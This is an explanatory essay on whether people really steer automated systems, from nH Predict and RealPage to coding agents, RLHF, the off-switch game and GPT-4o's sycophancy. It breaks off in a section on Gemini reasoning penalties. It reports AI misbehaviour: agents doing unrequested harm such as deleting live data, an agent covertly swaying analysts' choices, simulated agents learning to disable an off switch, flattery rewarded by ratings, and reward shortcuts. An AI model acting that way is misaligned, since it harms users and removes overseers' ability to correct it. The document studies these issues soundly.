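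As with immigration bond hearings, the people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, but many patients with good cases may be too ill to appeal. Chris Comfort, an executive at a hospice and palliative care hospital in New York, told Ross and Herman that some of his patients die before the appeal process ends.

A patient who wins an appeal may gain only a few days. A former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could start another review. Gloria Bent won two appeals over her husband's rehabilitation after brain surgery, but a third denial arrived a few days after the second win, and she lost that appeal. NaviHealth said it may issue another denial because an obstacle to going home is gone, such as when the family has installed a ramp, or because it disagrees with the contractor.

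The contractor decides whether one patient meets Medicare's criteria on a given day, while nH Predict estimates how long similar patients stayed. The forecast may be an accurate average even if ending this patient's payment was wrong. Reversing the denial therefore gives engineers no obvious error to fix, and the next similar patient can receive the same predicted date.

Successful appeals could still affect later forecasts if NaviHealth added the longer stays to its database, but it hasn't disclosed enough to show whether it does. Suppose the program averages the stays of 2,000 similar patients, and ten of them win five extra days each. The average rises by 0.025 days. If another 100 leave five days too early and never appeal, the average falls by 0.25 days, so the forecast becomes slightly shorter despite the successful appeals.

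NaviHealth's managers paid attention to appeals largely because they lengthened patients' stays. In 2023, a supervisor showed case managers that appeals had added tens of thousands of days within several months. Lynch said her supervisor told her that too many of her patients were appealing. Case managers had a reason to discourage appeals, because each one was likely to push their totals further from the forecast. The company said that, to improve its service, it asked patients why they had appealed.

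In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal, with the stated goal of "making the correct decision early in the process". That would help patients if the company took the same care with every case. The Senate subcommittee's staff suspected that it would focus on likely appeals rather than wrongful denials in general. If so, a patient's willingness to complain could affect how carefully the insurer reviewed the file.

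A class action could reach more people than separate appeals. The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and a judge allowed their contract claims to proceed. The claims depend on whether the company broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide coverage. A magistrate judge's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the program's goals and on whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. It also requires records of how the company evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, but lets UnitedHealth keep the source code private.

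The magistrate judge put off deciding whether nH Predict determines coverage. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs' experts until September 2026 to support treating the case as a class action. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing in August over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense. NaviHealth has changed its name to Home & Community Care, according to Becker's.

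### When the reviewer wants what the software wants

Therapists at naviHealth had a professional duty to their patients, which could conflict with the target. Property managers who use RealPage's rent-setting software have less reason to object to its answers, because the software is designed to increase rental income, which their employers want.

RealPage's main program, AI Revenue Management, predicts how likely people are to apply for an apartment and how likely current tenants are to renew. It recommends a rent based on these predictions and the number of apartments the landlord wants to lease. A landlord can sometimes earn more by charging higher rents, even if more apartments stay empty. In a hypothetical building of 100 apartments, renting 98 at $1,500 a month brings in $147,000, while renting 94 at $1,600 brings in $150,400.

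The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that its software reduced competition by using landlords' private data to recommend rents to their competitors. By the government's own account, a property manager can accept the recommendation each morning, keep the previous day's rent or override it. The law firm Clifford Chance (2024) counted more than 125 uses of "recommendation" or a variant in the complaint, and noted that the government didn't expressly allege an agreement among landlords on prices. On this view, landlords who are free to decline a recommendation still set their own rents.

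The government alleged that rejecting a price RealPage recommended took more time and effort than accepting it, and that RealPage's pricing advisors encouraged customers to follow the recommendations. Landlords could also turn on "auto-accept", which put recommended prices into effect without anyone reviewing them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the landlord Greystar gave a competitor its standard auto-accept settings, including the daily and weekly limits. Landlords also discussed their acceptance rates at a meeting of RealPage users.

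An acceptance rate would be a poor measure of the software's influence on rents. A property manager who always charged $20 less than the recommendation would override the software every time. But if the recommendation rose from $1,500 to $1,550, the tenant's rent would still rise by the full $50, from $1,480 to $1,530.

Most landlords would also gladly accept a higher price if they expected competitors to raise theirs. According to a complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General, a RealPage executive said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". Freedom to override matters most when interests differ. A landlord with many empty apartments might want to undercut the others, and a property manager may care more about filling a building than its owner does.

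The effect on rents is in dispute. Prosecutors said one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months, according to the investigative news organization ProPublica. This doesn't show what the landlord would have charged without the software. Stephen Weissman, a lawyer for RealPage, said the company believes its use of data has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

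### What the settlement changed

On November 24, 2025, the U.S. Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, which it explains in its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). The settlement needed a judge's approval, but RealPage agreed to follow the terms in the meantime. It included no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage*.

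| Feature | What the government alleged | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Data for recommending a rent | The software used competitors' private data | The owner's own data or public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Data for training the models | RealPage used competitors' private data | Private data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Limits on recommendations | Prices could go above a ceiling but not below a floor | Prices can pass either limit by the same percentage, which the landlord chooses |
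| Auto-accept | RealPage used it to encourage acceptance | Each landlord must choose its own settings |
| Declining a price | RealPage made this harder than accepting | RealPage may not obstruct it, or require or reward acceptance |

The rule on limits changes which prices the software can propose. Suppose the floor is $1,500 and the ceiling is $1,700. Under the alleged design, the software could recommend more than $1,700 but never less than $1,500. If a landlord now allows recommendations to go 5% beyond either limit, they can range from $1,425 to $1,785. A property manager who wants to fill an apartment may then get a lower recommendation without overriding the software.

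These rules leave the objective unchanged, since the software can still look for the rent that earns a landlord the most. The limits on data should make it harder for competing landlords to raise rents together. They may matter more to tenants than the right to decline a price, because they apply even when a property manager accepts every price. A compliance monitor will check RealPage's conduct for three years, and the Justice Department can extend that by up to 18 months.

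A ban on rewarding or requiring agreement might have had more effect at naviHealth, where some reviewers wanted to give patients more time. The company relaxed a different set of restrictions in November 2023. Until then, the nurses and therapists who handled requests for admission couldn't approve rehabilitation for most permanent nursing home residents and had to refer them to physicians. Staff told Ross and Herman that the physicians almost always refused, which the company disputed. That November, managers told the staff to use more of their own judgment. NaviHealth said the change came from an internal review and was unrelated to growing federal scrutiny. There are no published figures on how many more patients the staff approved afterward.

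Nobody in RealPage's daily review has a professional duty to tenants, and tenants cannot appeal a rent to an outside contractor. Dozens of tenants sued after ProPublica began reporting on the software in 2022.

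## Do people who approve an AI agent's actions steer its work?

Programmers who use an AI agent should be better placed than most reviewers to steer the system they review. They choose the task and can refuse anything the agent proposes with one keystroke. They also seldom have to answer to a supervisor for overriding it, as naviHealth case managers did if they kept asking for more days than the forecast allowed.

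The user of a coding agent describes a task in ordinary language. The model then works in a loop, reading files, editing them and running commands, and using each result to choose its next step, until it finishes or needs an answer from the user. The task description can be exact or vague. *Inference after coding agents* (2026), which deals with these tools in empirical research, contrasts a researcher who specifies the statistical method and the data's structure with one who just asks the agent to "find me something interesting".

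*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and each prompt led to around ten actions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A language model estimated these shares from the transcripts, so they are approximate.

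### Plans and permission prompts

An agent may ask people to approve a whole plan or a single action. Suppose a charity asks an agent to make its donor database cheaper to run, and the agent proposes deleting the records of everyone who hasn't given money for two years. A fundraiser who reads this plan can object that lapsed donors often come back. If the fundraiser sees only a later request to run a script called cleanup.py, the request doesn't show which records will be deleted. The fundraiser could find out by opening the script, but would have to do the same for every other request.

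Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which are requests to carry out a single action, but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands are probably safe and routine, so a careful reviewer might also approve nearly all of them. But the 97% approval rate covers only the requests that reached a person, and many users have arranged to see fewer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover anything run through Python or a similar tool, which in practice permits almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

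The gap between plans and permission prompts suggests that review works better when it is closer to the purpose of the work. A plan describes what the agent will do in terms the user cares about. There is also usually only one plan to read, while a user can get hundreds of permission prompts a day.

But there are other explanations. People may ask for a plan mainly when a task is difficult, so plans would contain more to object to. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't built anything yet, and some users may do it just to request a small revision. Equally careful reviewers would produce the same gap if 39% of plans and 3% of commands deserved rejection. To find out whether people judge plans better than commands, researchers would have to plant flaws in both and count how many people notice.

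### The planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action in the user's place.

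| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the automated check stopped 937, or 89%. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, the testers would have blocked only six that the check allowed.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the requests pile up. Automation bias can make it worse, but even someone who distrusts the agent may stop reading by the fiftieth request. The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain part of the decline.

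Programmers at work may miss dangerous commands more or less often than the testers did. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that no command could do harm in a test environment. A programmer approving a command that could delete an employer's customer records has more reason to read it. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual.

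The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't say how many safe commands its check would have stopped in the same sessions. At Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one blocked action, but some of those blocks will have been right.

Anthropic's records of real use show a difference in the same direction as the test. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database. However, users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. A language model graded the harm, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without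 stopping to ask.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In October it announced that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. Unless these users choose otherwise, they now approve individual actions only when the automated check can't settle the matter. For example, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the check blocks three actions in a row. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

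Users may have given up less control over the direction of the work than the change implies. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and auto mode blocked Claude when it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The block kept the agent to the request. But blocking such an action doesn't change the purpose of the request, whether a person or a classifier does it. A user who refused every dangerous command would still get whatever the request and the plan led to.

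### When a coin flip chose the agent's opinion

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested whether people stay in charge of those earlier choices. Fifty professional analysts with experience in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what, used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service for the members of a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board was deciding whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. It would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, but had not defined productivity.

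Each analyst therefore had to make four decisions, each with two defensible answers, and then a recommendation. For each decision, a virtual coin flip determined which answer the analyst's agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to make the strongest honest case for that answer. It was not allowed to invent data or hide unfavorable results, and it could change its position if the evidence was clearly against that answer. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

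The people approving the agent's actions agreed with the coin on 86% of the analytical decisions. They would have agreed about half the time if the agent had no influence. *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), a detailed though sensational report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, lists the rate for each decision.

| Decision | Possible answers | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
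| How to weight farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | By how much each group changed over time, or directly, with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled in the service, or the whole membership | 81% |

Any of these choices could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points. As an invented example, suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 6%, well above the board's threshold, and operating costs by 4%. Yield per euro of costs then rises by only about 2%, which is below the threshold. An analyst could do every calculation correctly and still reach either conclusion, depending on which measure the coin had made the agent favor.

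The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller. When the agent favored extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points and could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But by then many analysts had little left to decide, because their estimate was already above or below the threshold. In an unplanned analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service from the coin flips for the four earlier decisions alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

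Like the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, the analysts had formal authority, but the agent had much of the real authority. Unlike that boss, the analysts were qualified to judge every proposal they approved.

Many of the analysts may have had no opinion to defend. The agent stated its view first on 77% of the decisions, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. Having an opinion helped, but not reliably. In the 38 cases where the analyst expressed a preference first, analysts switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing an analysis plan. The agent built what the plan described but argued for changes on two of the decisions,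 and the analyst told it to go with its own recommendation.

### What the analysts remembered

After the task, the analysts explained in writing why they had chosen each option. In these explanations, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on every decision were about as confident in their recommendation as those who had resisted at least once (71 and 73 on a scale of 0 to 100).

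Some of the 85% may have been aware of the agent's influence, because the questionnaire asked only why they had chosen one option and not the other, and a person can give a good reason without saying who thought of it. Most also remembered correctly what they had decided. But anyone who read their explanations to check whether a person had exercised judgment would have found sensible arguments and little sign of the agent. The data scientist Stephen Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Turner's standard for signing an analysis is being able to explain why the choices suit the question and how the alternatives would change the conclusion.

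The board hired an analyst to decide what productivity should mean, or to ask, but in most cases a coin flip decided it. Both answers were reasonable, so agreeing with the agent was arguably not an error. But choosing the measure is the decision closest to the purpose of the work, and analysts followed the agent on it at least as often as on other decisions. This counts against the idea that people automatically review better when the question is closer to the purpose.

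The Claude Code users who rejected 39% of plans differed from the analysts in ways that might explain the contrast. The users wanted something from the software and could see when a plan would not deliver it. The analysts knew their methods but were new to farming and were working for an invented client. Their agent was also instructed to take a side, and an ordinary agent might present both sides more often. The trial used only one task with artificial data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started.

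Even without instructions to favor anything, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In the trial, the coin flips pushed about half of the analysts each way, so a board that compared their reports would have noticed the disagreement. If all 50 had used the agent without such instructions and followed it as often, most reports would have agreed, and the board could have mistaken one model's choices for the independent judgment of 50 experts. The researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report. Experience, education and low trust in AI did not reliably protect participants from the agent's influence, though a trial of 50 people is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

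Working without the agent appeared to be worse in other respects. Graders who did not know which analyses had involved AI found serious flaws in the method or code of three of the 50 done with the agent (6%) and six of the 11 done without it (55%). Analysts with the agent also finished sooner, with a median time of 65 minutes rather than 90. Chance alone would rarely produce such a wide gap in flaws, but the analysts behind those 11 had chosen to work without AI. They may have been weaker programmers, or different in some other way that affected their work. If the agent did cause some of the improvement, a cooperative would have to choose between an analysis with fewer mistakes and one whose judgment calls came from the analyst.

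### What people do besides approving

Approving actions is only part of how people control AI agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. They found that the developers oversaw the agents before, during and after a run.

Before giving the agent a task, some developers restricted what it could do, for example by listing files or actions that were off limits. Some also kept a file of standing instructions about the project, which one developer called "the most important asset". Others used the default settings and felt they had little control.

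The developers then planned the work with the agent. They asked it to justify its design, rejected parts of it, and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer sometimes wrote the central piece of code by hand when the agent kept misunderstanding what was needed. This goes beyond a veto, because the developer writes part of the proposal. Working this way was also difficult, because developers often didn't know in advance which details the agent would need and had to spell out things a colleague would have taken for granted.

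Most of the developers only glanced at the agent's activity while it worked, if they looked at all, and relied on signs such as an unusually long run to tell them something was wrong. Correcting the agent midway often failed, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Experienced users may intervene more selectively. *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a Digital Watch report on an earlier Anthropic study, says that they interrupt more often when something looks unusual, and that on complex tasks the agent stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it.

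In the interviews, the developers talked about checking finished work more than any other kind of oversight. Some read every line, particularly when the code had to fit into a larger system, and one scrutinized an agent's code more strictly than a person's. But reading code that someone else wrote is slow, and each correction could change other parts of the program, which meant reading it all again. So they took shortcuts, such as checking the plan and assuming the agent had followed it, skimming the agent's summary of its changes, or trusting it in areas they didn't know. One had released a feature in a programming language they had learned only a month earlier.

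These interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made it easy to check the results afterward instead of watching. A year later, Anthropic was promoting Claude Opus 5 as a model that people could leave running for hours. Longer runs produce more code to check and let more work build on a bad early decision. Plans and instructions written in advance would then matter more, but so would the risk that the agent does not follow them.

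Another shortcut was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and then stop reading the code, letting the agent rewrite it until every test passed. The tests then become the agent's objective, and whoever writes them has far more influence than someone who approves commands. But tests are still a proxy for working code, and Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on agents whose code passed its tests but did not work. At the charity, a test that checked only whether the donor database had shrunk would pass no matter which donors the agent deleted.

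## Does human feedback in training change what an AI model optimizes?

A programmer who refuses to let an AI agent run a command affects one task. Developers can also train a model on people's judgments, so that a single judgment influences the model's answers to future questions. The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which reviewers compare a model's answers and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of what they prefer. This makes the reviewers' judgment part of the objective.

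### From comparisons to a score

OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn GPT-3, a model that mainly continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their preferences. Finally, a learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers to about 31,000 prompts would get high scores from the reward model, without anyone rating those answers.

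The reward model gives each answer a score, r. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out the usual assumption about how scores relate to choices, which is that the chance of a rater preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions. A rater who thinks both answers are bad can only report which is better, so the scores will not show that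 neither was good enough.

In the final step, the algorithm raises the model's average score but subtracts a penalty if the model moves too far from its starting point. The penalty is a precaution because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of answers that raters compared, so its high score for a very different answer may be wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete proxies supports similar caution, since the harm in their model comes from optimizing a proxy too far.

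The size of the penalty also affects whose preferences the trained model reflects. Suppose a user complains of tiredness, and the model can either reassure them or advise seeing a doctor. The starting model gives each answer half the time, and 70% of raters prefer the reassuring one. The formula then scores the reassuring answer 0.85 points higher. With the standard form of the penalty, the best possible result of training is as follows.

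| Weight of the penalty | Reassuring answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 99% |

The raters' choices are the same in every row. The developers choose the weight, and at 0.2 the answer that 30% of the raters preferred almost disappears.

RLHF worked well for InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks that called for using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on tests of bias. The preference result partly measures how well OpenAI met its own target, since the company had trained the model to please these raters. But raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT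 about as often.

A comparison in RLHF therefore has a much wider effect than a rejection in the hypothetical benefits office, where rejections did not change the scoring. When raters mark down a kind of answer, the reward model gives lower scores to similar answers, including ones no rater has seen.

### Raters and the people who instruct them

Researchers as well as raters decide what counts as a better answer. OpenAI's researchers selected the prompts, gave job applicants a screening test, and hired and trained 40 contractors as raters. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) quotes the researchers as saying that they "write detailed instructions for each task". Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting model reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly the raters and researchers, rather than human values in general.

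The people who write the instructions have much more influence than any one rater. If 40 raters share the work equally and each chooses the reassuring answer over the medical advice half the time, one rater who starts always choosing reassurance raises its share of wins from 50% to about 51%. An instruction to prefer medical advice could change nearly all the comparisons at once. The instruction writers are in a similar position to the designers who turned the Dutch student grant law into code. Some companies now write down principles for their models and have consulted the public about them, but somebody still has to apply those principles to particular answers.

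Buyl and colleagues compare raters' work with a judge's. Principles rarely settle a case by themselves because they can conflict, and someone must then weigh them. In their example of a tired user, a rater might value accuracy, referral to an expert, or avoiding unnecessary worry, and each priority favors a different answer. A judge would normally have to explain the decision, and a higher court could correct it. A rater picks an answer without recording which principle decided the choice, and training can spread its effects across millions of conversations before anyone questions it.

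The team examined two sets of safety comparisons and found that raters had a great deal of discretion and frequently used it arbitrarily. That finding depends on the list of principles used in the analysis, because a rater with a good reason that was not on the list could look arbitrary.

People's judgments may also enter the training objective without fully reaching the model's behavior. Reward models trained on people's choices could reproduce the raters' priorities closely, but Buyl and colleagues found that RLHF might not be enough to pass them on to the language model. This is also why it can be misleading to say that a trained model "wants" approval. The training algorithm raises the reward model's score. By the strict definition Hubinger and colleagues use, the finished model is an optimizer only if it searches for answers using an objective of its own, and that objective need not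 match the score.

### Why a machine might leave the decision to a person

Raters cannot judge every situation in advance, so some researchers have asked what it would take for a machine to treat a person's objection as evidence about its objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model. A machine can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either let it proceed or switch the machine off. The machine's goal is to do what is valuable to the person, but it isn't sure how valuable the action is.

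Suppose an AI model calculates a 60% chance that an action is worth +10 to a person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The person knows which value is correct.

| Machine's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

In the off-switch game, waiting is the machine's best choice because the person will stop the action only when it would do harm. The machine can therefore infer from a refusal that the action was bad by the standard it is trying to meet. In the model of vetoes, a rejection only removed one option and gave the machine no information about the others.

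If the machine is certain that the action is worth +10, it gets 10 whether it acts immediately or waits for a person to approve, so it gains nothing by deferring. If the person might refuse by mistake, deferring is worse. Someone who wrongly refuses 10% of the time would reduce the average to 9.

An uncertain machine can benefit from consulting a person who sometimes makes mistakes. With the original odds of 60 to 40, waiting for the person who errs 10% of the time is worth 5, compared with 2 for acting immediately. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, waiting is better than acting if the person's error rate is lower than the chance that the action is harmful. A machine that puts the chance of harm at 40% should therefore consult anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, but if it puts the chance at 5%, it should consult only people who err less than 5% of the time.

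Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar trade-off when they assume a slightly more realistic person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. In their example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

Adult reviewers can also be too unreliable to help much. In Anthropic's test, people stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If the person in the game approved every good action and stopped 13.6% of the bad ones, waiting would have an expected value of about 2.5, compared with 2 for acting at once.

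Exaggerating a machine's uncertainty makes it less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grew more steeply when the machine had more actions to choose from. They recommend that designers represent the machine's real uncertainty accurately, rather than maximize it for safety.

The argument for having a machine defer to human review can fail if its designers leave out something that matters. Suppose they build a machine that values speed and low cost but forget privacy. It estimates a 1% chance that an action is harmful, when the true figure is 40%, and correctly expects the human reviewer to err 5% of the time. By its own calculation, acting immediately is worth 9.8 and asking first is worth 9.4, so it acts. With the true chance of harm, acting is worth 2 and asking first is worth 5.5. Even if the designers forced the machine to ask, it would calculate that a refusal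 was 84% likely to be a mistake. The reviewer could have pointed out what the designers forgot, but the machine's assumptions give it little reason to ask or to learn from the answer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct. According to the summary of their result in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a machine has less incentive to let a person switch it off when it is too certain of what the person wants and knows that the person is irrational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effects of wrong assumptions to later research. They also point out that the machine in their game can learn about the objective only from the person's decision. If it had other ways to learn, it might have less reason to leave the off switch alone.

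The game describes how a machine could be designed, not how RLHF works. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, with no measure of how certain that score is. The training algorithm therefore treats a score based on thousands of similar comparisons the same way as a guess about something unfamiliar. This is close to the overconfidence that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn about.

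### What an algorithm learns from being stopped

The off-switch game covers a single decision, but a person supervising a machine in training may step in thousands of times. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions and gradually favors those that bring more reward. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that when a supervisor sometimes replaces the machine's action with a different one, the effect on this process depends on the algorithm.

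In an invented example, a delivery robot can take a short route worth 10 points or a long one worth 7. Half the time it tries the short route, a supervisor stops it and it earns nothing. Q-learning, a common algorithm, values the short route at 10 points because it considers only what happens when the robot takes that route, so the robot will keep trying it no matter how often the supervisor steps in. An algorithm that only compares the total rewards of whole strategies counts the interruptions, so it will value the short route at 5 points and switch to the long one.

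Langlois and Everitt proved that, with enough exploration, Q-learning eventually learns the strategy that would be best if nobody interfered. One version of another algorithm, Sarsa, does the same. A second version accounts for interventions in future actions but not in the action it is currently choosing. Algorithms that maximize total reward directly adapt to interventions in both current and future actions.

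An algorithm that switches a robot to another route after a supervisor stops it is responding to the lost points, whatever the supervisor's reasons, even if the short route is dangerous. It would also favor a strategy that prevented the interruptions. In one simulated test, the algorithms that adapted to interventions learned to disable an off switch, while those that ignored interventions left it alone. In another test, a drink earned a small reward but made the machine's later movements partly random. The adaptive algorithms did better in that test because they learned to avoid the drink and the others didn't.

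Langlois and Everitt see another advantage in algorithms that ignore interventions. If the designers accidentally reward something bad, these algorithms keep attempting it openly, so the supervisor can notice the mistake in the reward. The tests used very small simulated worlds, so they are weak evidence about how a large language model would respond to being stopped.

The supervisor's interruptions affect how many points the robot collects, but not how many each route is worth. The short route is worth 10 points and the long one 7 under every algorithm. If the supervisor objects to the short route itself, the designers need to lower its reward. RLHF lets people do this because their judgments determine the rewards.

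### When users' ratings rewarded flattery

Putting more people's judgments into the objective doesn't necessarily improve it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too agreeable. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

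OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings can favor agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse.

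This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, the main signal might give an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9.

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Training favors the honest answer until the weight on users' ratings passes one-third, then favors the flattering one. This change comes entirely from the weights, so it can happen even if both signals are useful and every score accurately measures what it is supposed to.

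OpenAI reviewed the update before releasing it. The standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the required tests measured flattery, although OpenAI's written principles for its models explicitly discouraged it. The company chose to rely on the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

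The trial with users was a less independent check than it seemed. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. If people tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them, and its flattery will then count as a success in the trial. NaviHealth's length-of-stay target could make its forecasts look accurate in a similar way.

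The expert testers could notice something the ratings did not show because they used a different standard, but their doubts did not affect the reward or stop the release. Users had no say over whether OpenAI released the update, but their thumbs-up ratings changed the objective, even though someone who pressed the button was probably judging one reply, not voting for a more agreeable model.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and feedback, including from users, had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and was changing how it used feedback to give users' long-term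 satisfaction heavy weight. Long-term satisfaction would also be a proxy, probably a better one but slower to measure.

The company also promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block its release even when its metrics look good. This gives testers' judgment more weight but keeps it out of the reward, so it can remain a separate check on training.

How much users' ratings contributed is still uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update included several other changes, such as newer data and a different use of the model's memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. Ratings are also often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

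### A penalty on written reasoning

Google had a related problem in a training run that penalized a model for taking shortcuts. A model takes a shortcut when it gets a high reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes a test but doesn't work. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or software can check it for signs of shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google accidentally applied the penalty to this reasoning as well.

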